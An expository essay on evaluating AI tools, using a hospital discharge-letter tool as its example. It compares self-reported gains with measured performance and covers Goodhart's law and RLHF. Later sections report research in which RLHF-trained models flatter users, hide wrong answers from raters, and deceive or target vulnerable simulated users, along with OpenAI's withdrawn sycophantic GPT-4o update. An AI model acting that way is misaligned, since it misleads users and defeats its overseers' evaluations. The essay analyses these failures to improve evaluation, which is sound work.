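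The pooled comparisons should include the kind of choice the hospitals will face. If most of them compare a modern tool with a poor one, the proxy may fail to distinguish between two modern tools. The hospitals should also set some comparisons aside and test the predictions on those, since a formula usually fits the data that produced it better than new data. They would need to repeat this check when the technology changes. Error counts may have predicted correction time well when drafts were full of obvious mistakes, but a few subtle errors could take a doctor longer to find than many obvious ones.

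There is little published research to pool at present. Reiter's search found only 45 papers with quantitative impact data, covering many different tasks and outcomes. Individual cases are discouraging. On Etsy, the translation system that raters preferred had the smallest gain in BLEU of the three candidates, and in the STOP trial, smokers remembered the personalised letters better but were no more likely to quit. Companies that constantly run A/B tests can check predictions much more easily, because every test adds another comparison.

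A single hospital choosing between two tools cannot validate a proxy statistically. It can still use error counts to reject a dangerous tool without predicting anything about time. To support a claim about time, it would do better to time a few dozen doctors using both tools than to put the same effort into perfecting a score whose relationship to time it cannot check.

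## Finding out why reports and performance disagree

Suppose doctors report that the discharge-letter tool saves them five minutes a letter, but the hospital's logs show no saving. The doctors may be wrong, and researchers have found several reasons why people misjudge their performance. But the reports and logs may also cover different doctors or different letters, or the logs may be too imprecise to rule out a five-minute saving. The hospital should check for these problems before looking for a psychological cause, because they are common and easy to find.

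### Checking that the disagreement is real

A report and a measurement contradict each other only if they concern the same thing. The hospital could make the following checks:

| What may differ | How it could create a false disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Enthusiasts answer the questionnaire, but the logs cover everyone | Compare reports and times for the same doctors |
| Tasks | Doctors remember the long letters, where the tool helps most | Ask about particular letters that the hospital has timed |
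| Period | Doctors answer in the first week, but the logs cover three months | Match the dates |
| Baseline | Doctors compare the tool with writing from scratch, and the hospital compares it with a template | Name the baseline in the question |
| Definition | Doctors think only of typing, but the logs include checking the draft | Ask about the same stretch of work that the logs cover |
| Precision | The hospital timed too few letters | Calculate a confidence interval for the saving |

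Reports and performance measures can disagree because they define success differently. In the restaurant study, callers probably counted any recommendation as a success. The measurements may also be too imprecise to establish a disagreement. Suppose the logs show an average saving of one minute a letter, with a 95% confidence interval from three minutes lost to five minutes saved. Doctors who report saving five minutes could still be right, and the hospital needs to time more letters. A weak correlation between reports and times may also result only from unreliable measures.

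If the gap remains after these checks, the hospital can look for a cause. Interviews are a good way to find possible causes, but people often don't know why they misjudged something. To confirm a cause, the hospital has to change it and see whether the gap changes too.

### Less effort can feel like more speed

The best-known disagreement about speed comes from the trial of 16 developers that Reiter cites. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial in early 2025, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task. The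 developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured change | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

Becker and colleagues estimated the measured change with a regression:

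log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI)

AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so *b* is the effect of being able to use it. The forecast adjusts for the difficulty of each task, which matters because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

The disagreement passes most of the checks. The estimates and the times came from the same people in the same study, and the confidence interval is far from −20%. Developers logged their own hours, so the times were also self-reports, but the researchers compared a subset with screen recordings. The recordings gave a slowdown of 25% and the logs 24%.

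Reports and performance measures may not cover exactly the same tasks. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. If developers' final estimates drew partly on such work, they covered tasks that the timings did not. The developers' impression that AI saved them time might have been accurate elsewhere. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI shortened a task by about 21%, although with a wide confidence interval.

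The correlation between forecast and actual times was .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it, so the developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. The effect of AI is much harder to judge. Each developer completed about eight tasks with AI and seven without, the tasks took anything from minutes to hours, and nobody did the same task both ways, so a 19% difference would be almost impossible to notice.

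That explains why developers missed the slowdown, but not why they thought AI had sped them up. They may have thought so because the work felt easier. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, reviewing the output and waiting. One said that the work "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% continued to use Cursor, the AI code editor METR had provided, which suggests they valued something about it. Becker and colleagues classify the evidence for this explanation as unclear.

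*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that AI can make work feel easier without making it faster. The study had 1,237 US adults and used 24 short tasks, such as finding spelling errors or summarising an article. One group forecast how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with the language model GPT-4o. The forecasters expected AI to save 68.5 seconds a task. Times with and without AI did not differ significantly overall, though AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. People who used AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Forecasts for working alone were accurate to within three seconds on average, so the forecasters' error was specific to AI.

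Yu and colleagues suggest that people may expect AI to be fast because it lowers effort. Their design can't confirm this, because the forecasts and the effort ratings came from different people, and the forecasters had not done the tasks. A forecast also differs from a report of what a person has just experienced.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. In one experiment, people did two tasks either with AI or alone, then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% of the others, and they believed more strongly that it was faster. But in another experiment, easy tasks took ten seconds longer with AI, largely because people had to write a prompt, so experience with AI had strengthened a false belief. The researchers varied whether people used AI but not how much effort it took, so familiarity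 with the chat window could also have influenced their choices.

The hospital could test the explanation more directly by asking doctors to estimate their time and rate their effort as they sign each letter, then comparing the estimates with the logs. If the doctors underestimate their times most on the letters that felt easiest, effort is a likely cause. To confirm it, the hospital could give the doctors two versions of the tool that take equally long but require different amounts of typing.

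### What went wrong when METR repeated the trial

In August 2025, METR began another experiment with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the first trial), and more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change as well as large time savings.

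METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that probably benefited most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI.

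The timings had problems as well. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Others did fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one did none of them. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

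Analysing the same data in more detail cannot recover the missing tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. It reached an overall figure of 20% only by using values deliberately chosen to favour AI, to explore how much selection effects could matter. Neither METR trial is a good guide to how much today's coding agents help.

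The hospital would face the same difficulty if it waited too long to run its trial. Doctors who were used to the tool might refuse to be in the control group, or save their difficult letters for days when they were allowed to use it. The hospital should decide which letters count before assigning them, and record every letter that a doctor leaves out.

### Help can raise confidence as well as scores

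People also misjudge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. In the second of two experiments, 245 participants had to consult ChatGPT on every question and 207 worked without it. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for judging their own scores accurately.

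| | With ChatGPT | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in correct answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |

ChatGPT raised actual scores and estimated scores by about the same amount, so people overestimated their scores about as much without it as with it. This result does not support the title of the university's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

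The first experiment had seemed to show that AI made overestimation worse. It had no control group, so Fernandes and colleagues compared its 246 participants with 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study. In their statistical model, the tendency to overestimate was about twice as strong with AI. The second experiment did not confirm this difference. Fernandes and colleagues attribute this to its smaller sample, but the difference in the first experiment could also have come from comparing different groups of people.

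Still, ChatGPT made people more confident in their wrong answers, which could be dangerous in a hospital. Their confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Given a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer from the same participant, the participant would have been more confident in the correct one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance.

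Participants may have judged their answers by the assistant's reputation. After the first experiment, they estimated that ChatGPT alone would get 17.7 questions right, but it averaged 13.65. They estimated their own scores at 16.5, but they had got 13.0. They also thought they would have scored 11.6 without help, so they credited ChatGPT with about five extra correct answers. The comparison with the earlier sample suggests that it added about 3.5.

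Two other papers propose a more general cause. *Beyond the Steeper Curve (2026)* points out that people normally judge their competence partly by what they produce, and that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition (2026)* adds that instant, fluent answers remove the sense of difficulty that would normally prompt people to check. Both ideas are plausible, but in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, people with ChatGPT were no worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as they should have been if fluency were the main problem.

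To find out whether the discharge-letter tool has this effect, the hospital could have doctors write practice letters with and without the tool and rate their confidence in them, with errors planted in some of the tool's drafts. The hospital needs the group without the tool because doctors may be overconfident about letters they write themselves.

### Good results during use can hide poor learning

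A performance measure can also mislead if evaluators take it too early. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which gave hints without simply handing over the answers. A control group had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

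| Compared with the control group | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice grades | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Exam grades | 17% lower | About the same |
| What students believed | They had learned as much | They had done significantly better |

The practice grades were accurate, but they measured what students could do with AI. Many students with GPT Base relied on it, so they got little practice solving problems themselves. The students' beliefs, described in PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, were too favourable in both groups. Students with GPT Base thought they had kept up with the control group when they had fallen behind. Those with GPT Tutor thought they were ahead, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they were level. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several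 of the researchers work, adds that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

The students probably judged how much they had learned by how smoothly the practice went. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did (2026)* calls the wider problem a "satisfaction-effectiveness inversion", in which the features students rate highly are the ones that stop them from learning. For example, an immediate answer is pleasant but removes the struggle that would have helped the student remember it.

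The inversion does not always occur. GPT Tutor gave students a favourable impression of their progress without lowering their exam grades. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 274-person experiment in which people given hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, and those given no help by 1.85%. Whether AI harms learning seems to depend largely on whether it leaves the student any work to do.

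This matters to the hospital if it expects junior doctors to learn from writing discharge letters. Time and error counts could look excellent for months while the doctors fail to learn which facts a letter needs. After three months with the tool, some of them could write a few letters without it, and the hospital could compare these with letters by similar doctors who had never used it.

### Explanations that people like but do not use well

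Many AI systems explain their recommendations, and designers often ask users which explanations they prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people also make better decisions with the explanations they prefer. Participants judged from pictures of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each meal and was wrong about a quarter of the time. It explained its recommendations for half the meals by listing the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four pictures of similar meals.

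| | List of ingredients | Similar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Trusted more by | 65% | 35% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Most people preferred and trusted the lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the pictures. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, because the AI was usually right. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference in how many mistakes people caught, which matters most for safety.

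Explanations seemed to help compared with having none. Participants made 74% of decisions correctly with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% with no AI. The evidence for the difference between 74% and 68% is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test appears to treat about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Participants with explanations would have done at least as well by accepting every recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues obtained the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

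People's preferences also depended on what they were doing. When other participants had to predict the AI's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the pictures. So did eight of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both activities forced people to study the explanations, whereas people who were only making decisions could accept a recommendation without much thought. A designer who asked for preferences during the wrong task would have chosen the pictures for a reason unrelated to performance, even though the pictures were better for catching errors.

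The experiment used a simulated AI and short explanations, so its percentages don't apply to current language models. But the problem it identified still appeared in the 2026 study of 46 physicians, where sources that seemed to support the model's answer made physicians more likely to accept its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The hospital might find that doctors like a tool that links each statement in a letter to the patient's record, but it should also test whether they follow the links and notice when a statement doesn't match the record.

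### Systems that work but that people dislike

Sometimes people perform better with the system they like less. The pictures in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment are one example. The written descriptions in neonatal intensive care are another, since staff made better decisions with them but mostly preferred graphs. People may dislike a helpful system because it makes them think harder, because they are not used to it, or because someone else gets the benefit. For example, if the discharge-letter tool asks doctors to confirm every dose, the patient is safer but the doctor has more to do.

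Dislike reduces the benefit if people can choose whether to use a system. Suppose tool A saves four minutes a letter, but doctors use it for only 30% of letters, while tool B saves two minutes and doctors use it for 80%:

tool A: 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 minutes saved per letter on average

tool B: 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 minutes saved per letter on average

The less effective tool saves the hospital more time, assuming that each tool would save as much on the letters doctors choose as on those in the test. The hospital would have to check this assumption.

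Making tool A compulsory may not solve the problem, since doctors who resent the dose check could click through it without reading. The hospital should first find out what they dislike. If it is the layout, a redesign may fix that and keep the benefit. If doctors say that the check interrupts them at a bad moment, it may be causing problems that the trial did not measure, such as mistakes in the next task.

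People who don't dislike the system can also fail to notice a gain. In one study, AI scribes appeared to save 12 seconds per patient, which would be hard for any doctor to notice, though it adds up to four minutes over 20 patients. Other gains go unnoticed because people immediately fill the saved time with more work, or because someone else benefits, such as a family doctor who no longer has to phone the hospital about an unclear letter.

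### Is performance always the truer measure?

The studies of developers and students give strong reasons to trust measurements over self-reports about speed or skill. The developers were experienced and well paid, and had just spent weeks on the tasks, yet they were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no personal experience of the tasks to mislead them, were further off. If the hospital wants to know how long letters take, it should rely on the logs rather than the doctors' estimates, provided the logs pass the checks described earlier.

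Even a correctly measured completion time may be a poor measure of effort. In Yu and colleagues' first paper, time correlated with reported effort at .26, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation in effort. They conclude that completion time alone is not enough to describe efficiency. AI scribes sometimes seem to leave doctors less exhausted, but a hospital that only timed its doctors would miss this and might reject the tool.

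Timings can also miss differences in the quality of the work. Some developers in METR's second trial said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If two developers each spend an hour on a task but only one writes thorough tests, their timings won't show the difference. Such differences could favour working with AI or without it, since AI may make tests easier to write but may also lead people to hand in worse work.

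METR's second trial shows how much evaluators can learn from asking participants. In 2025, METR had found that developers misjudged their own speed. In 2026, it nevertheless relied on what developers told it to conclude that its timings probably understated the speed-up from AI. This was reasonable because developers knew which tasks they had held back and why, even though they couldn't know how long a task would have taken without AI. Without those reports, METR might have published a speed-up of 4% among new recruits as if it applied to developers in general.

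METR has since surveyed people about how much AI increases their speed and the value of their work (METR, 2026). It calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. They are flawed, it says, because respondents struggle with complicated quantitative questions, and useful because they are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be out of reach.

Continued use of a system doesn't show why people value it. Cursor was probably worth something to the 69% of developers who kept using it, but they may have valued ease, enjoyment or a speed-up that did not exist. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people used AI for 38% of easy tasks, nearly twice as often as a separate group had predicted, even though it saved no time. An evaluator who wants to know why people keep using a system has to ask them, then check the answers that can be checked.

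### Patterns, causes and the next test

The table lists four patterns of disagreement. In the first, people like the system but don't claim that it improved their performance, so they may not be mistaken. In the third, they claim a particular gain that the evaluator cannot find.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked but ineffective** | The work is less tiring or more pleasant; the system is new; it flatters its users; people like explanations that they don't examine | Ask about effort, enjoyment and usefulness separately; ask again after a few months; plant errors and count how many people catch |
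| **Effective but disliked** | The system demands more thought; the format is unfamiliar; someone else gets the benefit; it has a cost that nobody measured | Interview people who avoid it; measure the costs they mention; test a version without the disliked feature; record how often people use it when they have a choice |
| **Reported gain without measured gain** | Less effort feels like more speed; people overrate the assistant's accuracy; good results with help feel like learning; the missing tasks are the ones that gained most | Collect an estimate and a measurement for each task; include a control group; test people later without the system; list the tasks and people missing from the data |
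| **Measured gain unnoticed** | The gain is small or gradual; people fill the time they save; someone else benefits; the questions are too vague | Repeat the measurement to make sure the gain is real; check that quality has not fallen; ask about the specific gain; find out where the saved time went |

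## Using ratings or outcomes as a target for improvement

Evaluating a system doesn't normally change it, but if the developer uses the results to build the next version, the measure affects how the system behaves. Suppose the vendor of the discharge-letter tool adds a thumbs-up button to every draft and trains the next version to earn more thumbs-ups. That version would earn more if it got more doses right, but also if it worded doubtful statements so confidently that doctors stopped checking them. The vendor could therefore no longer take a rise in thumbs-ups as a sign that the letters had improved.

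### How approval becomes a training signal

Developers commonly train language models on people's approval with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or rate answers that the model has written. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because people could not rate the enormous number of answers that training requires. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores gives the chance that people will prefer one answer to the other:

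chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model is thus a proxy for people's ratings, which are themselves a proxy for what the developer wants, such as correct answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model will pick up that preference too. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users, even when they are wrong, sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training magnifies it. In the simplest case, where every agreeing answer gets one score and every correcting answer another, their result becomes:

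new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

Here β is the strength of the training, and the score difference is the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The score difference is then ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41.

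| Strength of training (β) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that agree | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore turn an occasional fault into the model's usual behaviour. Training magnifies good preferences too. If raters had preferred the correcting answer 60% of the time, the share of agreeing answers would have fallen to about 3% at a strength of 5.

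Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. These percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, because every question contained a false belief or a challenge.

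A developer could subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' bias exactly and keep the share of agreeing answers at 20%. But the developer would need a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the model could learn to agree in ways the program misses, for example by selecting only facts that support the user's belief.

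### Goodhart's law

A target does harm where it rewards something other than what the developer wants, and stronger training makes the harm worse. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Reiter gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is a little too sweeping, since selecting answers by their score made them more truthful on most of Shapira and colleagues' questions.

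Goodhart's law also means that evaluators can't assume a past correlation will hold once one of the measures becomes a target. Clarity ratings may have predicted accuracy among letter-writing tools whose vendors tried to make them good overall, but they may stop predicting it once a vendor trains a tool specifically to sound clear.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this seems to have happened. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

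The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only this reward, so how much it contributed is unknown.

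Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's answers had generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI released the new version because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

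The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it measured much the same thing that the training rewarded. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and a model that had learned to please users would do well on all of them. The experts' impressions did not depend on whether users were pleased. This case doesn't show that a developer should always trust its experts over its data, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out to be fine.

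OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction may help if people come to regret following flattering advice, but it will not help if they never find out that the advice was bad.

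### What flattering answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to flattery about their personal conflicts. In two experiments, 1,605 US participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. The disputes came from an online forum whose members had judged the person in the participant's position to be in the wrong. In a third experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

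The table shows how much the approving replies raised or lowered average answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
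| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to apologise or make amends. Most of these measures are self-reports, but participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one.

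In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed one chatbot in the third experiment to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. Neither chatbot had instructions to judge the conflict on its merits. Some participants may well have been in the right, and for them, feeling less need to apologise would not be a mistake. The evidence that flattery harms judgement is stronger for the imagined disputes, where the approving reply contradicted the forum's verdict.

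None of the experiments included a neutral reply, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer flattery to tactful, balanced advice. The experiments also can't show how much of each difference came from approval raising people's confidence and how much from disapproval lowering it.

Cheng and colleagues warn that training on such ratings would make models more sycophantic. They did not test this by training a model, but the warning is reasonable because training can greatly magnify a modest preference.

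### When raters cannot see the errors

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check a model's answers from before and after it was trained on approval. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

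The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One imitated human judgements of similar answers, and the other had learned from people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because students in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
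|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong answers accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained model backed its wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, it improved, and wrong answers misled people much less often.

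Later work has cast doubt on the question-answering results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained the answer. The reward models had not been given the passages, so the language model usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not have identified correct answers. They reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance.

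*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that many developers have to shorten texts, and that people with little time cannot check long documents either. The second point fairly describes many real raters, but it doesn't explain why the language model could not read the passage, and the readers in their study could at least look up part of it. Their question-answering results are best read as showing what can happen when training can make answers more persuasive but not more correct.

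The programming results are less doubtful, although the software also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming task or repeat any of the human evaluations, and they do not dispute the general risk.

The risk may be greater when developers train on feedback from users instead of paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may respond differently, but if a deployed model did the same, its average ratings would hardly reveal it, and the developer would have to check separately how the model treats vulnerable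 users.

### Whether measuring KPIs directly solves the problem

Reiter argues that Goodhart's law is not a problem for impact evaluation, because impact evaluation directly measures the KPIs that people care about. This is true when a KPI covers everything the organisation wants, but few KPIs do. For example, a company may track how long its support desk spends on each email, but it wants to solve its customers' problems at a reasonable cost.

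Suppose a new tool drafts shorter answers. Staff handle each email in seven minutes instead of ten, but an answer now solves the problem only 50% of the time, down from 80%. The effect on the company depends on what the other customers do. If they all keep writing until someone solves their problem, the average time per customer is:

minutes per customer = minutes per email ÷ chance that an answer solves the problem

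| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per email | 10 | 7 |
| Problems solved per answer | 80% | 50% |
| **If every unhelped customer writes again** | | |
| Minutes per customer | 12.5 | 14 |
| **If half give up after each failed answer** | | |
| Minutes per customer | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Customers who never get help | 11% | 33% |

Handling time per email falls by 30% in both cases. If every unhelped customer writes again, the desk needs more staff time than before, and the company will eventually notice. If half of the unhelped customers give up each time, total staff time also falls, by 16%, because a third of customers never get help. A manager who kept whichever version had the lowest handling time would end up with worse answers, even if every figure were accurate and nobody had cheated.

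Reiter could reply that the company should instead measure time per solved problem, which rises from 12.5 to 14 minutes in both cases. That would be a better KPI, but somebody has to establish which problems were solved, and organisations tend to track handling time because their software already records it. Return visits to a chatbot have the same weakness. They matter to the company's income, but Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that flattered them.

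Even with a perfect KPI, a company that picks the highest-scoring of many versions can overestimate how good that version is. Suppose it tests 20 versions that are all exactly as good as the current one, and each measured effect has a standard error of two percentage points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 3.7 points better than the current one on average. The company can correct this by testing that version again on new customers.

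Reiter's claim holds best when an organisation measures a broad outcome once, to decide whether a finished system works. The studies he describes also had safeguards, such as Moramarco's count of mistakes and the saliva tests in the STOP trial.

### Guards and what they cost

A guard measure is a second measure that should get worse if the target improves for the wrong reason. The support desk could record how many customers write again about the same problem within a week. This takes little effort, but it misses customers who give up. If the count also becomes a target, staff could lower it by making it harder to reply. Adding more guards makes false alarms more likely. If the company tests ten unrelated guards at the 5% level, a harmless update has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one. The company should therefore choose a few guards in advance and decide how much worse it will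 let each one get.

A held-out outcome is one that nobody uses to train the system or to choose between versions. For example, experienced staff could grade a random sample of answers each month for whether they solved the problem. At five minutes each, 200 answers would take about 17 hours. If 80% were good, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, small enough to notice a fall to 50% but not to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller fall, staff would have to grade about 2,900 answers a month, taking about 245 hours. The developer also gives up the chance to learn from the graded answers, because once it trains on them, it needs a new held-out outcome.

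Delayed follow-up means asking people again after they have seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested two shopping chatbots with 200 participants, each of whom needed a product with a particular feature. One chatbot had learned from ratings made immediately after a conversation, and the other from ratings made after the rater saw whether the purchase met the customer's needs. For both chatbots, a language model had played the customer and supplied these ratings.

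| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after they learned the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

A decision's value was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the participant bought nothing. For a suitable product, the value was higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. Immediate ratings could not distinguish between the two chatbots, although one led people to much worse decisions. Those ratings also correlated significantly with decision value for the chatbot trained on later ratings but not for the one trained on immediate ratings, which is the pattern Goodhart's law predicts. The chatbots used small, old models, and participants chose from prepared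 questions and answers, so the size of the gap may not apply to real shops.

Liang and colleagues avoided waiting for real consequences during training by having a language model simulate them. This works only if the simulation is reasonably accurate, and for many products and most medical advice, nobody has shown that it is.

Following up with customers is slow, and many don't answer. The support desk could ask customers after two weeks whether their problem had stayed solved, but those who gave up in frustration may be the least likely to reply. It could telephone a small random sample of non-responders to find out how much they differ from those who replied. While it waits for results, it could limit the new version to 5% of customers, which delays any benefit for the other 95% but protects them if its answers are worse.

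## Reaching a verdict from several measures

Deciding whether to use a system is harder when its results on several measures conflict. A support tool might please the staff but save them no time, or help some customers at the expense of others. Hastie and Belz warn against choosing the best system by a single measure, because one measure rarely covers every aspect of a system's quality. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for turning several results into one decision, and should choose it before seeing the results.

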